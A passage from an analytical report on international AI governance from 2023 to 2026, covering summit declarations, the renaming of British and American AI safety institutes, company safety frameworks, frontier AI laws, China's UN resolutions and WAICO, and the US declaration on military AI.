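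The New Delhi Declaration does not discuss biological weapons, loss of control or catastrophic harm, even in other words, and a complete absence is harder to explain away than a decline. It also omits bias, privacy, disinformation and human rights, all of which the Bletchley Declaration covered. The closest it comes to present harms is AI's demand for energy and the need to retrain workers. The summits therefore moved away from both frontier risk and present harms towards benefits, whereas the campaigners of 2023 had wanted a move from frontier risk to present harms.

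### Hosts, Washington and the newcomers

The host's power explains most of what happened in Paris. The French commission had set out its priorities well before the American election, and its co-chair later organised the summit. All the EU's member states had endorsed the statement by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The version they received the next day, the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), had only a minor change to its title. Vance spoke four days later, too late to have influenced the text.

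The change of government in Washington had more effect on who signed, and probably on the next text. Shivaram (2025), reporting for NPR, linked Vance's speech to Trump's criticism of Biden's more careful approach. If the Democrats had won, the United States might well have signed in Paris and asked for more on safety, because the Biden administration had supported both earlier summits. But there is no sign that France would have gone back to the British agenda.

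New Delhi is a more complicated case because host power alone may not explain the result. The Indian government chose the theme, but the text also avoids nearly everything the Americans had reportedly disliked a year earlier. It does not mention the United Nations, inclusivity, diversity or the environment, although it does discuss energy and natural resources. India had reason to want the American signature, since Fortune describes the two governments as repairing relations after a dispute over Indian purchases of Russian oil. If Indian officials wrote the draft with Washington in mind, they were acting like country A in the second version of the standards game. No public document shows that they did, and a text meant for China, Russia, Iran and the United States together would have been bland in any case.

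The third possible cause is demand from countries that had no say at the start. About sixty of the states that endorsed the New Delhi text had not been at Bletchley. Many of them have limited access to computing power and no company that can build a frontier model, so a summit about testing such models offers them little. According to the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres complained in Paris that most developing nations were "left out in the cold" while a few countries and companies raced ahead.

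This demand was real, and it explains why the hosts added the themes of access and skills. It explains less well why they dropped safety. At Seoul, ministers had addressed both severe risks and help for developing countries in the same statement. Kenya and Indonesia had both signed the Bletchley Declaration, and a poor country has as much reason as a rich one to fear an engineered virus. The hosts' own preferences, and in New Delhi perhaps American ones, better explain the omission.

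On any of these explanations, later hosts could change the summit agenda. France did lose support over its approach, because two leading AI powers stayed out, and Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused to sign. But the United States wanted even less about safety, so abandoning the British agenda can explain only part of that loss. India faced no visible consequences a year later. Of the 28 countries named in the Bletchley Declaration, 26 endorsed the New Delhi text, all except Nigeria and Türkiye. Governments that had agreed in 2023 on the potential for catastrophic harm did not insist on repeating it, and frontier risk did not appear in a declaration of this kind again until the Paris Declaration of November 2026.

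### Correction or loss?

Cuéllar defends the change. By his figure, half a million people attended the New Delhi summit, and on the convention floor they talked about crop yields, public services and jobs. He thinks this was a necessary part of building a safety agenda that the rest of the world could join, and did not dilute it. He called the earlier turn in Paris "predictable and reasonable", since governments would naturally go on to ask what the technology could do for healthcare or education. But he also thinks governments still take the risk of losing control of frontier AI too lightly.

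Ó hÉigeartaigh says the organisers in Paris had "not so much deprioritised as excised" the discussion of risk, just as the heads of leading companies were predicting systems that could outdo people at nearly all mental work. He adds that the organisers also said little about current harms. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to CSIS.

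People who had never wanted a summit about frontier risk were also disappointed. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, welcome a less Western agenda and note that India, unlike the earlier hosts, did not restrict the event to invited guests. But they say civil society groups were shut out of the main discussions on the day the heads of the big technology companies attended. The organisers put the summit's only all-women panel, where speakers raised this exclusion, in a distant room in the last session of the last day. Alanoca and Okolo see New Delhi as a continuation of Paris, with both hosts moving from governance towards innovation and national champions.

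The change is hard to accept as a full correction, because the campaigners of 2023 had objected to the influence of companies as well as to the neglect of present harms. By 2026 many more countries were taking part, and companies had promised to test their models in more languages. But companies were at least as prominent as before, and the signatories had dropped even the passage on bias and privacy that campaigners could once cite against them.

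Some critics of the change proposed alternatives to bringing back the old summits. Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2025 against steering India's summit back towards Bletchley's goals, because mixing extreme risk with inclusion and economic growth would produce weak results on all of them. He preferred a separate process among governments with technical expertise, limited to the most advanced models, and thought the Trump administration would find this less threatening than broad regulation. Campos and Touzet suggested that future summits could run on two tracks, one for frontier AI and one for AI in the public interest.

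## Which parts of the early framing survived in institutions and law?

Frontier risk became more firmly established in institutions and law even as summit hosts were dropping it from their declarations. Britain and the United States kept the testing institutes they had founded in 2023, though both renamed them. The scientific report that governments agreed on at Bletchley reached its second full edition, and twelve companies published safety frameworks. The EU, South Korea and two American states passed laws covering the most capable models. Work on bias and discrimination received less lasting support. The British institute began with a remit to study both but lost it in 2025.

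### A British model and its copies

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit but gave it a wider remit than the summit's. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four areas for its first tests: misuse, the strength of safeguards, loss of control and societal impacts. Societal impacts included privacy harms, biased answers and systemic discrimination. The institute's remit therefore covered problems outside the summit's scope, such as a chatbot giving women worse career advice than men.

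The institute had money but no powers. It could not block a release, would not certify any model as safe, and depended on companies to give it access voluntarily. The government promised to keep its annual funding at the 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

The United States announced its own institute in the same week, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call the British, American and Japanese institutes the "first wave" and judge that the British preparations for Bletchley heavily influenced all three. None of them had the power to regulate. By October 2024, seven jurisdictions had similar bodies, but some followed the model only loosely. Singapore gave the task to an existing research centre, and the EU's AI Office could also enforce the law.

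The model spread quickly partly because it was cheap and most governments could adopt it without legislation. This also made it easy for a later government to rename or close such a body. By early 2025, both governments that founded the first institutes had left office.

### New names in London and Washington

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in Britain's new Labour government, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. In June, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The table compares the original British remit with what the two governments announced.

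| Subject | Britain, November 2023 | Britain, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and cyber misuse | Included | Included | Included |
| Loss of control | Included | Absent from the announcement, but in a minister's letter ten days later | Not mentioned |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Dropped | Not mentioned |
| Fraud and child abuse images | Not mentioned | Included, with a new team on criminal misuse | Not mentioned |
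| Foreign AI models | Not singled out | Tests of models "wherever they come from" | A main task, especially for models from adversaries |

The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quotes Kyle's assurance that the British institute's work "won't change", but also states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ian Hogarth, still the institute's chair, said the focus had been on security from the start. The founding document had listed discrimination among the priorities for testing, though Hogarth may have fairly described where the staff had put their effort.

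Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute warned in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the cut could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed", including some the government had promised to tackle through the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that other programmes in his department dealt with bias, such as a competition for technical and social solutions to discrimination. The previous government had used much the same argument to keep bias out of the Bletchley summit. Labour ministers accepted it for the AI Security Institute too, which brought the institute's remit closer to the summit's original scope.

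They did not restore that scope exactly. Fraud and child abuse images are present harms, and they entered the remit because they are crimes. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) described a turn towards using frontier AI in defence, citing the UK institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory. The government described that partnership as a way to assess risks, so AI Now's claim was a prediction about where the work would lead.

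The American changes went further. In MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an American advocacy group welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The group had some basis for this, since the centre stayed within NIST, the standards agency, and would still make voluntary testing agreements with companies. But the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) limits the centre's attention to "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. In mid-2025, the risk of an AI system escaping its developers' control would have been hard to count as demonstrable. The centre was also to look for backdoors in adversaries' models and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". In Krasner's terms, the British reform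 was mostly a change within the regime, while the Americans had given their centre a purpose partly at odds with the cooperation that the Bletchley signatories had planned.

The American body then weakened without a formal decision to abolish it. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and the centre stopped publishing its findings. In August, members of Congress began asking why. In September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). The centre's latest name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

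In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. Critics told ABC News that political staff might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

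The American centre receives $10 million a year, the same sum that Araujo and colleagues recorded for 2024–25 and about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It kept its funding but lost its permanent leadership, its public reports and some of its independence, so its budget alone does not show most of what changed.

### A network for measurement

The institutes also formed an international network, which launched with ten members in San Francisco in November 2024, just over two weeks after Trump won the presidential election. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) based its mission on the statement that leaders had adopted in Seoul, which every member except Kenya had signed. The members planned to cooperate on research, testing, guidance and including countries at all levels of development.

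In December 2025 the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* uses the word "safety" only in the network's old name and does not mention risk. The minister responsible, Kanishka Narayan, spoke instead about trust as the foundation of progress. Before the New Delhi summit, members similarly described their work as strengthening the science behind AI evaluation (UK AI Security Institute, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*).

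The network kept working, and in July 2026 its members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance, for independent organisations that test AI models. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance explains how to choose what to measure, make results comparable and bring out a model's full abilities. If a model fails a test on designing toxins, for example, evaluators need to know whether it lacks the skill or they prompted it badly. Members drew in particular on an American guide from NIST, so an international text again started from an American one.

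Much of this guidance applies equally to frontier risk and present harms. The same methods can measure how well a model helps someone build a bomb or how well it answers questions in Swahili. Some of the members' other work still reflects the earlier concerns. Canada's institute, for instance, recommended that evaluators publish as much as they can but withhold test questions about chemical and biological weapons.

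The United States stayed in the network even though it had refused to sign the 2025 Paris statement and had removed "safety" from its own institute's name. The network's neutral new title may have made staying easier. But in July 2026 the network had the same ten members as at its launch, with neither China nor India among them, so by that measure it had made little progress on inclusion.

### The scientific report

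Britain's new institute also housed the secretariat for the scientific report that Yoshua Bengio led. Governments that had attended the Bletchley summit would nominate members of an advisory panel. According to the UK government, the report would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. This made it easier for governments with different policies to support the report.

Bengio's team published an interim version of the International AI Safety Report four days before the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, just before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, just before the New Delhi summit, with two shorter updates between them. Both full editions sort the dangers of general-purpose AI into three groups, but the second has fewer chapters on them.

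| Group | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Fake content and crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | Unreliability, bias, loss of control | Unreliability, loss of control |
| Effects on society | Jobs, the global research divide, market concentration, the environment, privacy, copyright | Jobs, human autonomy |

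The 2025 edition covered much more than the dangers that Britain had chosen for Bletchley. The 2026 edition was limited to emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bias, privacy, copyright and the environment no longer had their own chapters, though jobs still did. The report thus narrowed its scope a year after the British institute did, and bias was again among the subjects cut back.

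Some evidence suggests that the report influenced policy. In the letter explaining the British institute's new name, Kyle cited the 2025 edition as a warning that danger might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The press release ten days earlier had not mentioned danger from the models themselves. The previous government had commissioned the report, and now a minister from a different party was using it to justify keeping loss of control on the institute's agenda. This resembles the sequence Haas described for expert communities.

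The report had much less influence on the later summits. Two weeks after the second edition appeared, the governments in New Delhi avoided the word "risk" in their declaration. *Time* magazine reported that the United States declined to back that edition, after backing the first the year before. Bengio's team could carry on without a summit's endorsement because it had its own secretariat and funding from Britain.

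### What companies did after Seoul

METR found twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025, and ten of them were among the original sixteen signatories at Seoul. The other two, NVIDIA and the coding firm Magic, joined the pledge later. The six original signatories missing from METR's list are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu.ai and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute.

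Three of the twelve companies had published frameworks before Seoul, so the pledge can explain at most nine. The timing suggests that it did prompt several, since Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the pledge's deadline, the Paris summit. The deadline set in Seoul therefore still had an effect even though the host in Paris had lost interest in the subject.

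In late 2025 the research group SaferAI scored the quality of all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. The standard is demanding, and SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, had criticised the Paris organisers for neglecting safety. But strict marking alone does not easily explain the 52 per cent ceiling, because companies had barely addressed some of the criteria.

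Companies also loosened the part of the procedure that could set them back most. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the option to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had been the first company to promise to pause training whenever its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026, it replaced that promise with a weaker one, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little if others carried on. The Seoul pledge allows such revisions if a company explains them publicly. The practice of publishing a framework survived these changes.

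### From voluntary pledge to law

Legislators adopted similar ideas, though it is not always clear where they got them. The EU's governments gave the AI Act final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened, so the Act's duties for powerful models, such as testing and incident reporting, can't have come from the Seoul pledge. The Act's code of practice, which explains how developers can meet those duties, came fourteen months later and is much closer to what the companies had promised in Seoul.

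California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies its main duties to developers that train models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and have revenue above $500 million a year. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and due to take effect in January 2027, has similar rules. South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026. The table compares their main provisions with the Seoul pledge.

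| Seoul pledge | EU code of practice | California | New York | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks throughout a model's life | Required | Explain how, and publish summaries at release | As in California | Required above a computing threshold |
| Publish a safety framework | Give it to the AI Office; publish a summary where needed | Required | Required | Not required |
| Set thresholds | The company sets risk tiers | The company sets thresholds | The company sets thresholds | Not required |
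| Hold a model back if the risk is too high | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Not required | In the original bill, then removed | Not required |
| Link with Seoul | Some of the same experts; a general instruction to consider international approaches | Findings refer to companies' voluntary frameworks | Modelled on California | Resemblance only |

The main evidence linking the EU code to the early debate in Britain is that some of the people who shaped that debate also helped draft the code. Bengio chaired one of the drafting groups. Marietje Schaake, who had led the session on society at Bletchley, chaired another, and one of its vice-chairs was Markus Anderljung, lead author of the 2023 paper that gave "frontier AI" its narrower meaning. They were far from the only contributors, as nearly a thousand companies, academics and other organisations took part. The dangers the code singles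 out are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which also overlap heavily with those raised at Bletchley.

In the findings at the start of California's SB 53, legislators describe safety frameworks as a practice that the major developers had already adopted voluntarily, but complain that not all of them report consistently. This connects the law directly to the companies' frameworks and only indirectly to the Seoul pledge, which had prompted several of those frameworks. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, said her state's law built on California's. The original New York bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but she and the legislators removed this ban when they aligned the text with SB 53.

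South Korea, which hosted the Seoul summit, passed a law requiring developers of very large models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. This is close to the first step of the pledge, but the similarity is the only visible link between them. Many other documents contained the same idea, and the law does not require a framework or thresholds. The law did give the country's AI safety institute a statutory basis, which would make the institute harder to close than its British or American counterpart.

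These laws also differ in how they treat present harms. The EU and South Korea each use a single act to regulate both frontier models and AI used in hiring and lending. California's and New York's frontier AI laws deal only with catastrophes, which SB 53 defines as more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Legislators in both states handle discrimination and deepfakes in separate bills. An early emphasis on frontier risk did not prevent rules on present harms.

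Britain put frontier AI safety on the international agenda and had the best-funded testing institute, but it had not passed a law on frontier AI as others had. Ritchie and colleagues noted in July 2025 that the government elected the previous year had promised to regulate the development of frontier AI but had yet to do so.

### Money, experts and the cost of turning back

Budgets and staff explain the British institute's survival reasonably well. By the time of the election, it had a team of researchers, agreements with companies and several years of promised funding, and the new ministers found it useful for their own aims. Budgets and staff do not explain the American case, where a steady budget did not protect the body's leadership or its right to publish.

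Both new governments also cared about national security, so testing for biological and cyber misuse suited them, while work on bias did not. Strange's argument about power and interests would predict much the same result without path dependence. The institutes are better evidence of an early advantage because a government that wanted security testing in 2025 could redirect an existing team instead of building one.

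Expert networks account for more of the wording. The same fairly small group of researchers wrote the scientific report, advised governments and helped draft the EU code, and they brought their concern about loss of control to each task. Ministers who had no part in Bletchley then encountered that concern in the documents they received. But the experts needed official positions to have this influence, and they could not make the hosts in Paris or New Delhi include their conclusions in a declaration.

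Sunk costs only partly explain why the frameworks survived. The money a company has already spent writing a policy gives it no reason to keep an expensive promise, as Anthropic's revision shows. The low cost of continuing to publish mattered more. Once a dozen companies each had a framework, a law requiring one added little to their costs and put their less careful competitors under the same duty. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Large developers in California can still rewrite their thresholds, but they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. They also can no longer drop their frameworks, though the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue.

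## What became of first moves made by China, at the UN and on military AI?

Governments also made early moves outside the G7 and the first summits. China published a programme for governing AI two weeks before Bletchley, but the rest of the UN accepted only a weakened part of it. The United States proposed rules for military AI in February 2023, and no other country publicly endorsed them until it had revised the text. Both governments were great powers as well as early movers, and both took their texts to more than one forum. These cases help separate the effect of timing from the effects of power and choice of forum.

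### A Chinese programme before Bletchley

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, at a meeting of countries in the Belt and Road, China's programme of foreign infrastructure investment. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023) explained the initiative in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* by saying that AI brings major opportunities and "hard-to-predict risks" that require a global response. Five days after the announcement, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang (2023), asked in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* for the text to be circulated as a document of the General Assembly, where all UN members have a seat.

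The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) covers many of the dangers that the Bletchley signatories would list: disinformation, bias, loss of privacy, and misuse by terrorists. It also calls on developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. But the Chinese government framed the issue differently, presenting unequal access as a central problem and blaming "exclusive groups", technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". It argued that all countries, whatever their size or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI", and proposed a larger voice for developing countries and talks within the UN on an institution to govern AI.

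China had an obvious interest in some of what Xi said. He spoke a day after the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced chips to China, the International Business Times reported. But a government with no dispute with Washington could also object to a few rich countries writing the rules for everyone.

The Initiative came too late to influence the Bletchley Declaration, since the British draft communiqué is dated 16 October. China signed the Declaration although it did not include China's clause on equal rights. China's proposals had a better chance at the UN, where developing countries have most of the votes.

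### Two resolutions in four months

The United States made the first move on AI at the UN General Assembly. *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* is the Assembly's first resolution on AI as such, and members adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, according to SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*. The American ambassador said that AI posed "existential, universal challenges" and gave political deepfakes as an example, much as Kamala Harris, in London, had applied "existential" to present harms. The ambassador also stressed how AI could help end poverty and save lives.

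Much of the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024), as reproduced by AGORA, resembles the Hiroshima code. In it, states encourage testing before release, channels for outsiders to report flaws, physical security, and labels on AI-generated content "where technically feasible". The G7 had added physical security and the feasibility qualification to the White House commitments of 2023. So the whole UN membership had now formally approved American policy as amended by the G7. The resolution goes further than the code on human rights by calling on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. It does not cover military AI.

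China's resolution followed on 1 July with more than 140 co-sponsors, and members adopted it by consensus too. It is about *capacity building*, or helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to use and govern a technology. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the American measure "more general", according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. He thanked the United States for its positive role but criticised a new American proposal to restrict investment in Chinese AI.

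The US-led resolution is mostly about what every government should do to make AI safe and respectful of rights, including helping poorer countries. The China-led resolution is mostly about what richer countries should provide, such as training, joint laboratories and technology "on mutually agreed terms". For example, a health ministry in Malawi would find more guidance on testing diagnostic software for bias in the US-led resolution, but more support in the China-led one if it wanted someone else to pay for the computers.

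China's 2024 UN General Assembly resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, repeats a run of forty words from the earlier American resolution, listing the stages of an AI system's life and the qualities it should have. It also uses "safe, secure and trustworthy", the White House's heading for its own programme in July 2023, four times, not counting a citation of the American resolution's title. China's diplomats had good reasons to reuse this wording. UN delegations often repeat language that members have already approved to avoid arguing about it again, and a consensus text needed American consent.

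The Chinese Initiative lost much more of its content before the UN adopted the resolution. Li (2024), in *UN Adopts China's Resolution on AI Cooperation*, a report in a Chinese state newspaper, says the resolution embodies the Initiative's core principles. That is fair for the principles on development, but "equal rights" became "equal opportunities", with a reminder to respect intellectual property, and the sentence on human control disappeared. Members supported a central UN role in "international development cooperation", which the UN already had, instead of an institution to govern AI. The published record doesn't show who asked for these changes. The addition on intellectual property would have suited the United States, whose companies own much of the technology, but also Europe and Japan.

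### A panel and a conversation

UN members created two new bodies, but neither is the institution China proposed. They promised a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, and the General Assembly set up both in 2025. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members from all five UN regions and reports every year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings all 193 member states together with companies, researchers and campaigners. Neither body can set rules, and their mandates are short: three years for the panel and only one more session for the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

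Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report that Britain commissioned, co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. In their first report, they chose not to recommend policies, because doing so would politicise the evidence. The report Britain commissioned follows the same rule. Bengio may have brought this early British choice to the UN, but the UN's climate panel had already worked in a similar way for decades.

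The panel's report covers more subjects than Bletchley did, from human rights to child safety and the economy. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. The panel also warns that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lag behind. The estimate supports China's complaint about concentration, although China is the second-largest holder. The warning about agents is much closer to Bletchley's concerns.

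The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first. Most other groups, such as companies and campaigners, put safety first. This suggests that the priority China had promoted was closer than Britain's to what most governments wanted, but it doesn't show that China persuaded them. Developing countries had asked for technology and training in UN talks long before 2023, and China may have chosen a cause that already had majority support.

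The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a child safety pledge. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) says he also proposed a global fund for skills, data and affordable computing. The main written result was a summary by the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the summary's recurring themes as the AI divide, capacity, human rights and the protection of children.

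Chairs can write such a summary without asking anyone to sign it. That makes disagreement easier to record, but gives governments nothing to carry out. In a closed discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, some specialists called the Geneva talks abstract, while others thought the talks gave Global South governments their first real opportunity to influence how the world governs AI.

### Shanghai's own organisation

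Ten days after Geneva, China had an intergovernmental organisation of its own. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it in July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, where China also issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Wang and Jiang, researchers at a Fudan University centre on AI governance, describe the plan as the start of a move from principles to mechanisms and projects.

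On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, signed the agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026), the signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Cameroon, and WAICO operates outside the UN system.

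The chair's statement from the conference (World Artificial Intelligence Conference, 2026) shows what China could say when it wrote the text alone.

| Subject | Chinese Initiative, October 2023 | China-led UN resolution, July 2024 | Shanghai chair's statement, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | "equal rights to develop and use AI" | "equal opportunities", with respect for intellectual property | "equal rights, opportunities and rules" |
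| Control | "AI always remains under human control" | Absent | The same words as in 2023 |
| Foreign restrictions | Opposed as "unilateral coercive measures" | Concern about "actions inconsistent with international law" | Stable supply chains and fair competition |
| Open source | AI available "under open-source terms" | Benefits and "potential risks" | Encouraged "in a responsible manner" |
| Bias | Avoid it in data, design and use | Take "proactive measures" against it | Absent |
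| The UN | Talks on a UN institution to govern AI | Central role in development cooperation | Central role in global governance, with WAICO outside it |

The terms "equal rights" and "human control" were dropped from the UN text but reappeared in the chair's statement in Shanghai. This shows continuity in Chinese policy, but it is weak evidence of whether other governments accept the wording, since nobody had to sign the statement. Bias, a present harm, stayed in the UN text through the negotiations but is missing from China's statement, although that statement does cover jobs and workers' rights.

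In a point with no counterpart in 2023, the statement also asks the world's leading AI companies to develop models "with prudence", equip them with guardrails and guard against systemic risks from frontier models. By then, Chinese models were much closer to the frontier. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group links China's greater interest in safety to that progress and to an aspiring global leader's need to engage with shared concerns.

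Even the repeated phrase may not have meant the same thing each time. Rebecca Arcesati, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, points out in the same collection that "control" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In his speech at the conference, Xi also spoke of "loss of control", his first known use of the term about AI specifically. Arcesati doubts that he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese regulators still pay most attention to information security and political content.

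Xi said WAICO was meant to answer "the call of the Global South". According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), his offer included 5,000 places on training programmes over five years, cooperation centres with regional bodies such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. He also objected to countries "overstretching the national security concept", presumably a criticism of American export controls.

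Western specialists disagree about how much WAICO matters. Some of those cited by Tanner and colleagues thought it was for show, with few African members and no clear commitments. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina's collection that China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations had little success, but she thinks WAICO has more to offer countries that can't afford the best American models and distrust institutions they didn't help to build. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the conference, thinks China intends WAICO to compete with other institutions, but that its programme overlaps with the fund Guterres proposed, so the two could work together.

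WAICO's membership doesn't yet show a division into two camps. Indonesia and Brazil had also agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, and Kazakhstan joined WAICO three weeks after joining Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips and AI. WAICO started with 29 signatories, one more country than Bletchley had and about 15 per cent of UN members. Unlike the Bletchley signatories, its members have agreed to create an organisation with a headquarters, which is harder to abandon than a declaration. Its influence will depend on money and staff, and in early December it was less than five months old.

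### A Pentagon policy for other armies

The United States moved first on military AI. On 16 February 2023, the State Department published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy and invited other countries to endorse it. *Autonomy* here means operating without further human intervention after activation, as when a drone finds its own way to a target. The declaration also covers software that advises commanders or screens staff for promotion.

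The contents of the 2023 US declaration on military AI came largely from policies the American military already had. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article published for the American Society of International Law, traces them to the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy and its five ethical principles of 2020. NATO adopted very similar principles in 2021. In January 2023, a few weeks before the declaration, the Pentagon updated Directive 3000.09, its rules on autonomous weapons. The directive requires senior officials to review most such weapons before development and again before use. The declaration calls for comparable oversight in other states.

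The United States argued that AI could give commanders better information and so reduce mistakes and civilian deaths, provided that armed forces tested it properly and obeyed existing law. Its officials called this approach "responsible speed" and saw no need for a treaty. Most states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons wanted a binding agreement, and an official of Stop Killer Robots called the American declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". The declaration set standards that many armies lacked, but it also gave governments something to sign in place of a ban.

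For more than eight months no other state publicly endorsed it. On 1 November 2023, Kamala Harris announced in London that 32 states had endorsed it. Within two weeks the number had reached 45, according to the South China Morning Post, which noted that China was not among them. By March 2024 more than 50 states had endorsed it.

The text had changed, but less than the slow start might suggest. The opening paragraph of the February version, published by the U.S. Department of State (2023), has seven substantive sentences. Three are identical in the later version, and two gained only the words "functions and". In *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, Depp (2024) attributes most of the other changes to negotiation over single words.

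One of those words appears to come from NATO. In February the Americans asked states to take "deliberate steps" to minimise unintended bias, which was the Pentagon's own phrase. In November this became "proactive steps". Depp sees a greater stress on dealing with bias early. But *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) quotes NATO's principle on bias, which begins with "Proactive steps". Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser, had helped to develop the declaration. The likeliest explanation is that the allies preferred their shared wording to the American original.

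The important change was the removal of a clause on nuclear weapons. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* reported that the February text asked states to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to decisions about using these weapons. The American nuclear strategy of 2022 contains a similar passage. The November text does not mention nuclear weapons. According to Depp, many of the signatories had objected that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would help to legitimise them. States without nuclear weapons had therefore removed the clause that mattered most for the United States.

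Depp also writes that the Americans dropped a promise to keep discussing and promoting the measures, but the November text that Steene and Jenks reprint contains such a promise. The endorsing states later held a plenary meeting and formed working groups. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that this process stopped in 2025 with the change of administration. In January 2026 the renamed Department of War published an AI strategy that calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism" and mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle.

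### The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

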